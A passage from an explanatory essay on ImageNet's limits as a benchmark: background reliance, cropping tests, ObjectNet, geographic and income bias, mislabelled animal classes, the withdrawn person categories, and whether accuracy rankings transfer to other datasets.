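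Networks were less accurate when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds than onto matching ones, so they must have been using information from the matching backgrounds. Cutting and pasting leaves odd edges that could lower accuracy by themselves, but both sets of images have them. Networks also classified backgrounds with no object in them better than chance, which is about 11% with nine classes.

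A badly chosen background could make a network misclassify up to 87.5% of the objects that it otherwise got right. This figure is a worst case, because it counts an object as a failure if any one of many mismatched backgrounds changes the answer. If each of 200 backgrounds had an independent 1% chance of changing the answer, about 87% of objects would fail at least once. The gap between the two pasted versions is better evidence of how much backgrounds ordinarily matter.

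Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on the background. Higher ImageNet accuracy therefore partly reflected better recognition of the object, even though a network can label an image correctly without recognising the object.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for individual spurious features, which tend to appear with a class in the photographs but aren't part of what the class means. They searched inside a trained network for components that push it towards a class, looked at the images that activate each one most, and picked out those that responded to something other than the object. Then they collected photographs that contain the feature but not the object. The network classified graffiti without a train as "freight car" and a feeder without a bird as "hummingbird".

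These networks have to choose one of 1,000 classes even when none is right, and "hummingbird" is a reasonable guess for a hummingbird feeder when "feeder" isn't on the list. The result shows that the network has learned to associate feeders with hummingbirds, but photographs without birds can't show how often that association determines its answer when a bird is present.

### Cropping out the rest of the picture

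In a different test, Volkov and colleagues cut out every box they had drawn around the objects in the validation set and had models classify each crop. The 96,051 crops covered 33% of the photograph on average. The researchers also calculated accuracy using only the largest crop in each photograph. The wider crops described earlier, which contain one object and as much of its surroundings as possible, cover 82% on average. The last three columns show the change in accuracy from whole photographs, in percentage points.

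| Model | Type | Whole photograph | Largest object | Every object | Wider crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.4% | −10.8 | −33.5 | −13.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 90.5% | −11.0 | −31.4 | −13.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 88.3% | −8.7 | −24.6 | −11.6 |
| DINOv3 | nearest training images | 87.8% | −9.3 | −32.3 | −13.3 |
| SigLIP2-g | zero-shot | 89.0% | −6.8 | −17.6 | −10.1 |
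| SigLIP2 | zero-shot | 88.5% | −7.1 | −19.3 | −10.6 |
| SigLIP | zero-shot | 88.0% | −6.7 | −18.9 | −10.7 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal | 75.4% | −5.6 | −15.7 | −9.6 |

Volkov and colleagues conclude that supervised models lose up to 33 points when objects are cropped out of their surroundings, and that multimodal models are much more robust. But most of that loss probably comes from a change in the task, because a model is right on a whole photograph if it names any one of the labelled objects, whereas with the crops it has to name all of them, about two per photograph.

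Assuming each of the 48,114 labelled photographs supplies one largest crop, the published figures allow a rough comparison between those crops and the rest. EVA-02 gets 80.6% of the largest crops right and about 35% of the rest, SigLIP2-g gets 82.2% and about 61%, and Gemma 4 gets 69.8% and about 50%. EVA-02 and SigLIP2-g therefore differ mainly on the smaller objects.

Small crops also differ from photographs in size and resolution. A box that covers a tenth of a picture is only about a third as wide, so the software enlarges it about three times to fill the same frame, which blurs it. Volkov and colleagues think the supervised models do badly on crops because their training used full images and included few small, tightly cropped objects. That would explain the result even if the models don't rely especially on background.

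Every model scores lower on the wider crops than on the largest tight crops, even though the wider crops contain more of the surroundings. If missing surroundings were the main cause of the losses, models should score higher on the wider crops. Which object the model has to name seems to matter more than how much of the picture remains around it. Models do score 6 to 20 points higher on the wider crops than on the full set of tight crops, but the wider crops leave out boxes that overlap, so the two sets contain different objects.

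These objections cast less doubt on the difference between supervised and zero-shot models, because every supervised model loses more than every zero-shot one in all three columns. The evidence on multimodal models is weaker, because Gemma 4 is the only one with crop results and it starts from a much lower score. When it has to name every object, Gemma 4 keeps 79% of its whole-photograph accuracy, compared with 80% for SigLIP2-g and 63% for EVA-02.

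### When the background is good evidence

The background can help a model identify an object. Suppose a blurred animal is equally likely to be an ox or an Arabian camel, both ImageNet-1k classes, and grass appears behind 80% of the oxen and 5% of the camels. If the animal is standing on grass, the odds are 16 to 1 that it is an ox, a probability of 94%. A model that ignored the grass would be wrong more often on photographs like these. But relying on the grass would produce wrong answers on a grassy farm that keeps camels.

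People also use context to recognise objects. The annotators who labelled a minivan's wheels beneath a balloon relied on context because the wheels were too small to recognise by appearance. The reviewers who accepted "taxi" for an unmarked yellow car had first identified the city from a bridge behind it. But the experiments with outlines and silhouettes show that people can also recognise objects without context, which the networks in those experiments mostly couldn't do.

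### Larger and language-trained models

Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, compared how well 50 people and 1,038 networks recognised objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. The first images were black-and-white and broken into fragments, which a viewer has to join into an outline. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people did well even with few fragments, while most networks barely beat chance. Only models trained on about five billion images came close to people.

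Training on more images doesn't help on every test. DINOv3 also learned from a very large collection, but it lost 32 points when it had to classify every crop. It labels a picture by finding similar ImageNet training images, which are whole photographs, so how a model produces its answer may matter as much as its training data.

The annotators also marked photographs in which the object is a toy, a drawing or another likeness. These likenesses often have the right shape but the wrong surface, like the cat with elephant skin, though without the artificial editing. On the 410 of these images that have a single label, EfficientNetV2 scored 9.8 points lower than on all single-label images. The drop was about 4 points for EVA-02 and the zero-shot models, and 1.3 to 2.3 points for the three multimodal models. EfficientNetV2 still got 79% of the 410 images right, more than any of the multimodal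 models, so it can't be relying on the real object's surface alone.

Models trained with language can also name an object by reading text in the image instead of recognising the object. In 284 single-label photographs, the annotators judged that a person would have to read text to name the object. SigLIP2-g got 96.1% of these right, compared with 89.7% of all single-label images, and Qwen3-VL got 91.5% right, compared with 76.0%. EfficientNetV2, which was trained without language, still got 82.0% right, so it must have used something other than reading, perhaps the typical packaging or the look of a familiar logo.

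Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks will stay biased towards texture however much data they get, because of their design. Two results count against the strong form of this claim. Geirhos and colleagues raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 81% by changing only its training images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* found that newer training methods and designs, including the convolutional network ConvNeXt, greatly reduce the reliance on local shape.

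## Which photographs did the collection leave out?

ImageNet has few photographs of things that people don't usually photograph, label with an English noun and post online, such as a chair lying on its side in a bathroom or a bar of soap in a poor household in Nepal. The validation photographs came from much the same kind of search as the training photographs, so they have mostly the same gaps, and accuracy on them doesn't measure how well a model handles what is missing. Researchers found these gaps by collecting other photographs or by examining where the existing ones came from.

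### Chairs on their sides

People who post a picture of a chair usually show it upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes and told them, at random, which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object, and whether to shoot from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. Workers lined the object up with an animated box on their phones that showed the required rotation. The team described the objects in words, with almost no pictures, so that workers wouldn't look for one particular kind of chair. Of 95,824 photographs, 50,000 passed the checks. They cover 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet-1k classes.

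On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet's photographs than on ImageNet's. In a preliminary check, seven people got about 95% of ObjectNet's images right.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to rooms, rotations and viewpoints. For each class, they ranked the rooms by how well a ResNet-152 did in them, then averaged these rankings over the classes. The best and worst rooms differed by about 15 points. They reason that this gap would be close to zero if rooms didn't matter. The same method gave gaps of about 15 points for viewpoints and 20 for rotations.

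However, ranking the rooms separately for each class creates a gap even when rooms don't matter. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. If a network is right 29% of the time in every room (the overall accuracy of this ResNet-152), the standard error for one room is about 7 points, and the best and worst of four rooms will differ by about 15 points on average by chance. The gap from chance is smaller for classes the network nearly always gets wrong, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the 15 points, but it could explain much of them. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points doesn't depend on any ranking, so this problem doesn't affect it.

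*Objaverse* (2022), a collection of 3D computer models of objects, allows a cleaner test of rotation because the object and background can stay the same. The team rendered each object from 12 random directions on a plain background. Networks recognized the object in at least one of its 12 pictures far more often than in any given picture. This shows that direction matters, although networks would do better with 12 tries than with one even if their failures were random.

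Borji thought that part of ObjectNet's drop came simply from framing, because many of its photographs show a whole corner of a room, while ImageNet's tend to show one object close up. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the figures Barbu and colleagues had published, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own results on the uncropped photographs. In one comparison, accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

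Even with the smaller gain, the drop is roughly 25 to 35 points. On ImageNet, cropping lowers accuracy instead. Volkov and colleagues found that supervised models lost 9 to 11 points when given only the largest object. ImageNet's photographers had mostly framed the object already, so cropping closer removes useful surroundings, while on ObjectNet it does some of the framing that the photographer didn't do.

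Some of the remaining cases are hard for people too. The first version of Borji's study, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), includes objects half hidden by the hand holding them, objects in dim light, and a pet food container that people can recognise only by reading its label.

Models trained on far more data have almost closed the gap. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of zero-shot models that Meta trained on 5.4 billion captioned images. The largest scores 88.2% on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet and 85.4% on the ImageNet validation set, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the second covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, it scores 79.0%.

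The smallest of these models shows that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on such photographs. It scores 78.4% on ImageNet, about the same as ResNet-152's 78.3%, but 71.9% on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, where ResNet-152 got 29%. The two teams may have given their models different lists of possible answers, which would explain some of that gap but surely not all 43 points.

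ObjectNet may now be open to the same kind of overfitting as ImageNet. Its licence forbids adjusting a model's parameters on its images, but researchers can still choose a training method by its ObjectNet score. Bolya and colleagues developed their method partly by its average accuracy on six test sets, including ObjectNet. Adding heavier random cropping, brightness changes and mirror images to the training raised that average by 0.7 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4.

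### Grooms in chain mail

ImageNet doesn't record where its photographs were taken, but researchers can work out the country for some of them from their web addresses and accompanying text. *No Classification without Representation* (Shreya Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) did this for the full collection of 14 million images. About 45% of the images it could locate came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, though India and China have more than a third of the world's people and the ImageNet team had translated its search queries into Chinese. The located images may not be typical of the rest, and the figures don't describe ImageNet-1k separately. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) mapped the ImageNet photographs that came from Flickr and also found very few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

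Shreya Shankar's team then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A network trained on ImageNet-1k often classified these as "chain mail", a kind of armour. It was much less likely to recognise them than the grooms in ImageNet's own test images.

The validation set could hardly have exposed this. If one of its 50 groom photographs came from India, a network that misclassified every Indian groom would lose one image in 50,000, or 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. If 2.1% of the validation images came from India and a model were 20 points less accurate on them across all classes, its overall accuracy would be only about 0.4 points lower, and nobody could tell why without knowing which images came from India.

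DeVries and colleagues measured how image-recognition accuracy varied with household income using Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household goods. Photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. The researchers tested five commercial image-recognition services and a network with 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They counted a system as right if a human judge accepted any of its first five guesses. Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10 points lower in homes with less than $50 a month than in those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems mistook a bar of soap in a Nepali home for food.

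The researchers suggest that the gap arises because datasets contain few photographs from poor countries and because their builders mostly search in English. A Flickr search for a noun in Hindi returns visibly different pictures from a search for the same noun in English. The researchers didn't test how much of the gap each cause explains. The companies presumably trained their services on their own data, so the results reflect object recognition in 2019 more than ImageNet in particular.

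Some of the gap may come from Dollar Street's labels. Its photographers documented what families use for a given purpose, so a photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show a clay pot that keeps food cool, and a model that answers "pot" is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels with the objects pictured and found a mismatch in about 38% of images, averaged over topics. That figure is rough because language models did most of the comparing. Replacing the object's name with its function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", shrank the gap between rich and poor homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP, a zero-shot model.

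Relabelling can't remove the whole gap, because the same kind of object often looks different in poorer homes. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compares photographs from low-income and high-income homes class by class. Floors differ most in texture, pose and pattern, and diapers in colour, shape and texture.

Other objects have no class at all. Nwatu and colleagues listed the 100 rarest objects in their version of Dollar Street, such as the calabash, and found only eight among ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes. LVIS, another image collection, covers 28 of the 100 with only 1,230 classes. ImageNet-1k leaves less room for household goods because 398 of its classes are animals. A model's ImageNet accuracy can't reflect how well it recognises a calabash, because ImageNet-1k has no calabash class.

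Recent models still do much worse on Dollar Street than on ObjectNet. Bolya and colleagues' largest model gets 62.3% on Dollar Street, and the label problem probably accounts for part of the shortfall.

### Which jay?

Wild animals are a useful check on the collection because biologists know how many species there are and where they live. Luccioni and Rolnick studied which animals are included in ImageNet-1k's 269 wild-animal classes and their photographs. The dataset has 93 classes of mammals and 27 of insects, though there are about six thousand known species of mammals and a million of insects. Of the 25 bird classes that name a single species, 60% live in the United States, compared with 8.4% of the world's bird species. The only eagle class is the bald eagle, the American national bird.

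A set of correctly labelled photographs can also be lopsided. All 50 validation images of "jay" show jays, but 62% show the blue jay, one of 49 species. A network that recognised only blue jays would get 31 of the 50 right. One that got all 50 right might still fail on the many species that never appear, some of which look nothing like a blue jay. Neither accuracy on the class nor accuracy averaged over all 1,000 classes would show this failure.

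In five classes of fish, including tench and sturgeon, 61.6% of the images include people, often anglers holding up their catch. A network could learn to treat a pair of hands as a sign of a tench, which would raise its accuracy on the validation images.

In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick also report that 12.3% of the wild-animal images have the wrong label, from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. Some of these errors have the same geographical slant. The "goldfinch" class is meant for the European goldfinch, a bird of Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90% of its images are wrong, and most of those show the American goldfinch. A network that learned to label the American bird "goldfinch" would score well on the class but might not recognise the European one.

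The validation images that Luccioni and Rolnick studied came almost entirely from Flickr, so Google Image Search, which they blame for much of the bias, can't be the main reason for it in those images. The likelier explanation is that Flickr's users in those years were disproportionately American, or at least posted pictures of American birds.

### The person categories

Full ImageNet has 2,832 categories of people, drawn from WordNet like the rest. In 2019 Kate Crawford, of the AI Now Institute, and the artist Trevor Paglen criticized these categories in an essay, *Excavating AI*, and an online artwork, ImageNet Roulette. The essay describes a photograph of a smiling woman in a bikini whose label is a string of sexual insults, and one of a young man drinking beer who is labelled an alcoholic. The artwork used a model trained on the person categories to label photographs that visitors uploaded.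 Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019) reports that the labels included "woman", "person" and "microeconomist", and that many were racist. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project "a provocation" meant to show that classifying people this way is unscientific and can be deeply harmful.

In 2009, ImageNet's builders tried to keep out offensive terms by dropping categories that WordNet marked as slurs or derogatory. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including Li, Deng and Russakovsky of the original team, acknowledge that this filter missed many. They asked 12 graduate students to flag any category that was offensive, or that could offend when applied to a stranger, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593 categories, which held 600,040 images, about half of all the images in the person categories.

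Most of the remaining 1,239 categories were unsuitable for a different reason: a photograph can't show whether someone belongs to them. A picture doesn't reveal whether someone is a philanthropist, for example. The original voting was supposed to screen out such categories because workers would disagree about them, but workers who share a stereotype will agree. The team judged that only 158 of the 2,832 categories were suitable for training image recognition.

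The ImageNet team announced the removal in September 2019, and an updated version of the full collection followed. In a reply printed by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal as a first step but doubted that such technical fixes would settle the deeper problem of who gets to classify people and for what purpose.

The criticism applies to the full collection and to any model trained on it, but hardly to the benchmark score. The three classes of people in ImageNet-1k supply only 150 of the 50,000 validation images, and the filtering didn't affect them. Accuracy on the full collection wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because a model that labeled the young man with the beer an alcoholic would have been marked correct.

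## Does a better ImageNet score mean a better model elsewhere?

Models rarely score the same on other images as they do on ImageNet, but their ranking holds up much better. If two networks were trained on the same data, the one that scores several points higher on ImageNet usually also scores higher on other photographs from the web. On images from camera traps, microscopes and eye clinics, though, a few extra points on ImageNet often bring no gain.

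### Training on one collection and testing on another

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple program to guess which of 12 well-known datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. That may not be surprising, since the datasets had different aims and some held mostly street scenes. But on cars cropped from pictures in five of the datasets, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

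They then trained a program on each of six datasets to pick out pictures containing a car, and tested every program on all six. They scored the programs by average precision, which is 100% when every picture with a car ranks above every picture without one. On average, each program scored 53.4% on its own training dataset and 27.5% on the other five. The program trained on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 34.4%.

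Scores can also rise on other collections. When the task was to find people, the ImageNet program scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% elsewhere, because two of the other collections were much easier for it. A score depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the quality of the program.

Torralba and Efros attribute dataset bias to the choice of pictures, the way photographers frame things and loosely defined labels. Another cause, which gets less attention, is the pictures that don't contain the object. A program learns what a car is partly from pictures without cars, and these differ between datasets. When Torralba and Efros tested with a mix of object-free pictures from all six datasets, performance on three of the datasets dropped by about 20%.

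Modern networks also lose accuracy on new pictures of ImageNet's own classes. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from web pages. They selected pictures by caption alone, keeping a picture if its caption contained one of a class's names and was also close in meaning to the class's WordNet definition. The second rule helps with classes like "cougar", which has "puma" as one of its names, a word that usually means the sportswear brand on the web. The rebuilt dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 classes.

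Networks trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Their accuracy fell another 5 to 10 points when Shirali and Hardt weighted each class by how often it appears in LAIONet, instead of weighting all classes equally as ImageNet does.

Shirali and Hardt think networks do worse on LAIONet because ImageNet's workers saw the pictures before choosing them. A caption like "our whippet" contains very little information about the picture, so choosing by caption brings in whippets in profile, under blankets and half out of the frame. Workers who see the candidates tend to keep the ones that look most like a whippet, which makes the class more uniform. LAIONet's pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost two-thirds of the classes, and networks did worst in the classes where the difference was largest.

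Two further checks support this. The version of ImageNetV2 (the rebuilt validation set) made up of pictures that nearly all workers had accepted was about as uniform as ImageNet, while the version with the lowest acceptance was closer to LAIONet. Shirali and Hardt also searched LAION for pictures whose captions nearly matched the original captions of ImageNet pictures. The pictures they found were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes.

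Some of the drop may still come from wrong labels, since no person checked the labels. Shirali and Hardt argue that LAIONet's pictures are no harder than ImageNet's, because CLIP's accuracy on the two differs by only 2 percentage points. That is weak evidence, because LAION's builders had used CLIP to remove pictures that didn't match their captions.

### Where the order of models survives

Torralba and Efros used the same method on every dataset, so their results can't show whether the better of two methods on one dataset is also better on another. Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models. The models lost accuracy on new photographs, but for those trained only on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet scores closely predicted the new scores. On a scale adjusted for the limits at 0% and 100%, a straight-line fit explained nearly all the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet,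 a set of photographs of household objects in odd positions.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the ImageNetV2 result with 219 models and found similar linear relationships on other tasks. One task was to classify satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. Across 162 models, accuracy on the older images explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on the newer ones. However, this relationship is between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images for the same task, and doesn't involve ImageNet scores.

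Classifiers can also keep their order on a test designed to be unfair. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) pairs objects with the backgrounds of other classes and looks for the hardest combination. The combination it found lowered the average accuracy of 18 classifiers to 42.4%, from 49.8% on random combinations. The classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy lost the most, and no classifier fell behind one it had reliably beaten.

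To use an ImageNet network for a different task, such as telling models of aircraft apart, people have to adapt it to new classes. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) adapted 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, to 12 datasets of food, pets, aircraft, textures and other subjects. The table gives the correlation between the networks' ImageNet accuracy and their average accuracy on the new datasets. A correlation of 1 means the points, one per network, lie exactly on a rising line.

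| What they did with the network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Froze it and fitted a linear classifier on top | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned all of it on the new dataset | 0.96 |
| Trained the same design from scratch, all 12 datasets | 0.55 |
| Trained from scratch, the 7 datasets with under 10,000 examples | 0.29 |
| Trained from scratch, the 5 larger datasets | 0.86 |

Kornblith and colleagues found the correlation of 0.99 only when they retrained every network with the same settings. With the designers' published copies, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Some designers had used techniques such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each label. Four choices of this kind changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but they changed accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 networks.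 A setting that adds half a point on ImageNet can therefore make a frozen network considerably worse on other datasets, though the settings mattered much less after fine-tuning.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether researchers would have arrived at the same network designs with a different benchmark. They took 1,000 WordNet nouns that are not in ImageNet, found 1,000 pictures for each by caption alone, and trained six landmark designs, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, from scratch. The best reached about 50% accuracy, against 85% on ImageNet, partly because ImageNot's labels are unreliable. But the six ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each percentage point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of 0.46 points on ImageNot.

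An experimenter who knows the expected order may keep adjusting a design until it ranks where expected. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt tuned only the learning rate, its schedule and one other setting, and gave every design the same options and number of runs. As a result, some designs may not have reached their best performance.

Six designs would fall into a particular order by chance only one time in 720. But these six span nearly 30 points of ImageNet accuracy, so the experiment mostly tests whether large leads carry over. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, the two newest swapped places, though the gap between them was smaller than the margin of error. ImageNot also resembles ImageNet, since both consist of web pictures sorted under 1,000 nouns, and it doesn't cover pictures from other sources. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite ImageNot among their main evidence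 for trusting rankings more than scores.

### Why the scores fall on a line

Miller and colleagues describe a simplified world in which such lines must appear. Each picture is a point in a space with very many dimensions. The pictures of two classes form two round clouds, and a classifier is a flat boundary between them. In the new test set, the distance between the clouds has changed by a factor α and their width by a factor γ, and the clouds have also drifted in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, so the drift hardly affects any classifier. The other two changes affect all classifiers alike:

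Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 81.5% and one with 80% falls to 72.2%. Both old scores are too high for the new pictures, but the ranking of the two classifiers stays the same.

The proof requires the drift to be unrelated to the classifiers. It doesn't apply if the new pictures were chosen because particular classifiers get them wrong, as in ImageNet-A, or if some of the classifiers have already trained on pictures like the new ones.

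### Models that have seen more pictures

Taori and colleagues found that training on more varied data was the only thing that made models more accurate on several kinds of new photographs than their ImageNet scores predicted, and the gain was small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes did 2.1 points better than predicted, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures did 1.5 points better. Quantity alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million pictures did 0.2 points worse than predicted.

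The gains have since become much larger. Bolya and colleagues' smallest model ties with ResNet-152 on ImageNet but is far ahead of it on ObjectNet. Still, extra data doesn't always move a model off the line. When Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on satellite images, accuracy rose on both the older and the newer images, but the networks stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch. The same procedure produced a different line on pictures from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a camera trap in a new place but not with satellites, which always look straight down.

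### Pictures that nobody posted online

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that Kornblith and colleagues' 12 datasets, though varied in subject, all came from the web, often through keyword searches, much as ImageNet did. They therefore fine-tuned 19 networks on each of six datasets made for practical purposes. The table covers the networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the task, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each point of ImageNet accuracy.

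| Pictures | Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | name the animal | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Retinas | grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Cells under a microscope | identify and locate proteins | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Skin lesions | detect melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaves | name the disease, if any | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Satellite images | classify land use | 0.05 | 0.00 |

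At a slope of 0.11, ViT-5's 0.6-point lead over its predecessor on ImageNet would correspond to a 0.07-point lead on the camera traps.

When networks with better ImageNet scores do no better on another dataset, the reason may only be that there is nothing left to gain. That is probably true of the satellite images, on which most of the networks exceeded 99%, but there was still room to improve on the retina images. The winning entry in a public contest on that dataset scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors. Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 0.896 with larger images, more varied training pictures and extra data. ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, reached 0.890 with similar help, so the changes to the training mattered more than the choice of network.

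The narrow range of networks can't explain why Fang and colleagues' results differ from Kornblith and colleagues' either, because the earlier study used an even narrower range. Fang and colleagues' procedure can't explain it, since it gave a strong correlation when they repeated the earlier experiment on CIFAR-10. The most likely remaining explanation is where the pictures came from. By a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, the six practical datasets are further from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets are.

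Among the six practical datasets, however, distance from ImageNet doesn't predict the slope. Microscope images of cells look nothing like ImageNet photographs but have the steepest slope, while ordinary photographs of cassava leaves have almost none. Fang and colleagues found that for four of the six, a network's average result on the other five predicted its rank on that dataset better than its ImageNet accuracy did.

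Newer models show a similar pattern in ecology. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 frozen models by fitting simple classifiers to their outputs for nine tasks, such as recognising species in camera-trap pictures and telling individual beluga whales apart. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in the models' scores on these tasks. Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of scores, was 0.55 across all 46 models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet.

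Stevens concludes that the higher-scoring model on ImageNet does worse in ecology about 22% of the time, and about 30% of the time among the best models. These figures are probably too low, because they come from putting Spearman's ρ into a formula, (1 − ρ)/2, that is correct for Kendall's τ but not for ρ. On the same data, ρ is usually larger than τ. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the figures are closer to 31% and 36%.

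However, the evidence that ImageNet becomes a worse guide among the best models is weak. The 95% interval for the 0.42 correlation runs from 0.15 to 0.65, which includes the overall figure. Looking at a narrower range of models also lowers a correlation, even if the underlying relation stays the same. For example, a correlation of 0.9 over a wide range of models would fall to about 0.57 among models whose ImageNet scores are only a third as spread out. The same effect lowers the correlations in Fang and colleagues' table, but it doesn't flatten the slopes.

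Choosing by ImageNet score would still have found the best model for the ecology tasks in Stevens's main comparison, which lists the top model of each of 11 families. SigLIP 2 came first on both, with 88.9% on ImageNet and an average of 43.5 on the ecology tasks. The two rankings differ below it. BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of living things, has only 80.0% on ImageNet but averages 41.7 in ecology. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both have 86.7% on ImageNet, but DINOv2 averages 41.7 in ecology and AIMv2 averages 36.9.

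Improvements from training on ImageNet's labels also carry over only partly to other datasets. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) took six models trained on captioned images and trained them further on ImageNet-1k. Most of the gain on the ImageNet validation set also appeared on ImageNetV2, but the gains on datasets of bird and butterfly species were much smaller.

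### When a gain in one place is a loss in another

A higher score on familiar pictures can go with a lower score on unfamiliar ones. Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between the two scores on Camelyon17, a dataset in which models classify small patches of tissue by whether they contain tumour. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

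Teney, Oh and colleagues looked more closely at this dataset in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten copies of one network, each trained from a different random start, and retrained only the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, the versions that did better at the known hospitals did worse at the new one. The differences at the known hospitals were small, so they also trained versions that were pushed to rely on different features, and the trade-off became obvious. They found the same trade-off to some extent in four of five other datasets.

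A model can do better on familiar data but worse on new data if it relies on a feature that is helpful in one place and misleading in another. Suppose the tissue itself is enough to classify 90% of the patches correctly, and the only clue for the other 10% is the colour of the stain. The colour indicates the right answer 80% of the time at the known hospitals and 20% of the time at the new one. A model that uses the colour scores 98% at the known hospitals and 92% at the new one, while a model that ignores it and guesses on those patches scores 95% at both.

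Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such trade-offs because they mostly compared finished models of different designs, which tend to rely on similar features. When they plotted only the versions trained for ten passes through the training data, with all ten copies together, the trade-off was no longer visible.

None of these experiments uses ImageNet accuracy as the familiar score, so they don't show that the ImageNet order reverses anywhere. But ImageNet does have wrong labels, which could contribute to a reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative, because a model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. Beyer and colleagues' ResNet-50 moved slightly in that direction when they trained it for longer. The nearly perfect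 line on ImageNetV2 is only limited reassurance, since its builders repeated the original procedure and its photographs may share some of the same mistakes.

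## Is choosing among 1,000 labels the same as recognising objects?

Choosing among 1,000 labels overlaps with recognising objects, but it is a narrower and odder task. A model can lose points for naming an object that is in the picture but isn't the labelled one, and it never has to notice that none of the labels fit. These differences matter most when people compare a network's score with a person's. Researchers disagree about how much they matter when comparing two networks.

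### What the fixed list does to a score

Of the 1,000 labels, 120 are dog breeds. A network that becomes five percentage points more accurate on those labels, and no better on the rest, gains 0.6 points overall, which is the size of ViT-5's lead over the previous best network of its type. The overall score can't show where such a gain came from. Shankar and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for dogs, other animals and inanimate objects, which would show whether the improvement was limited to dogs.

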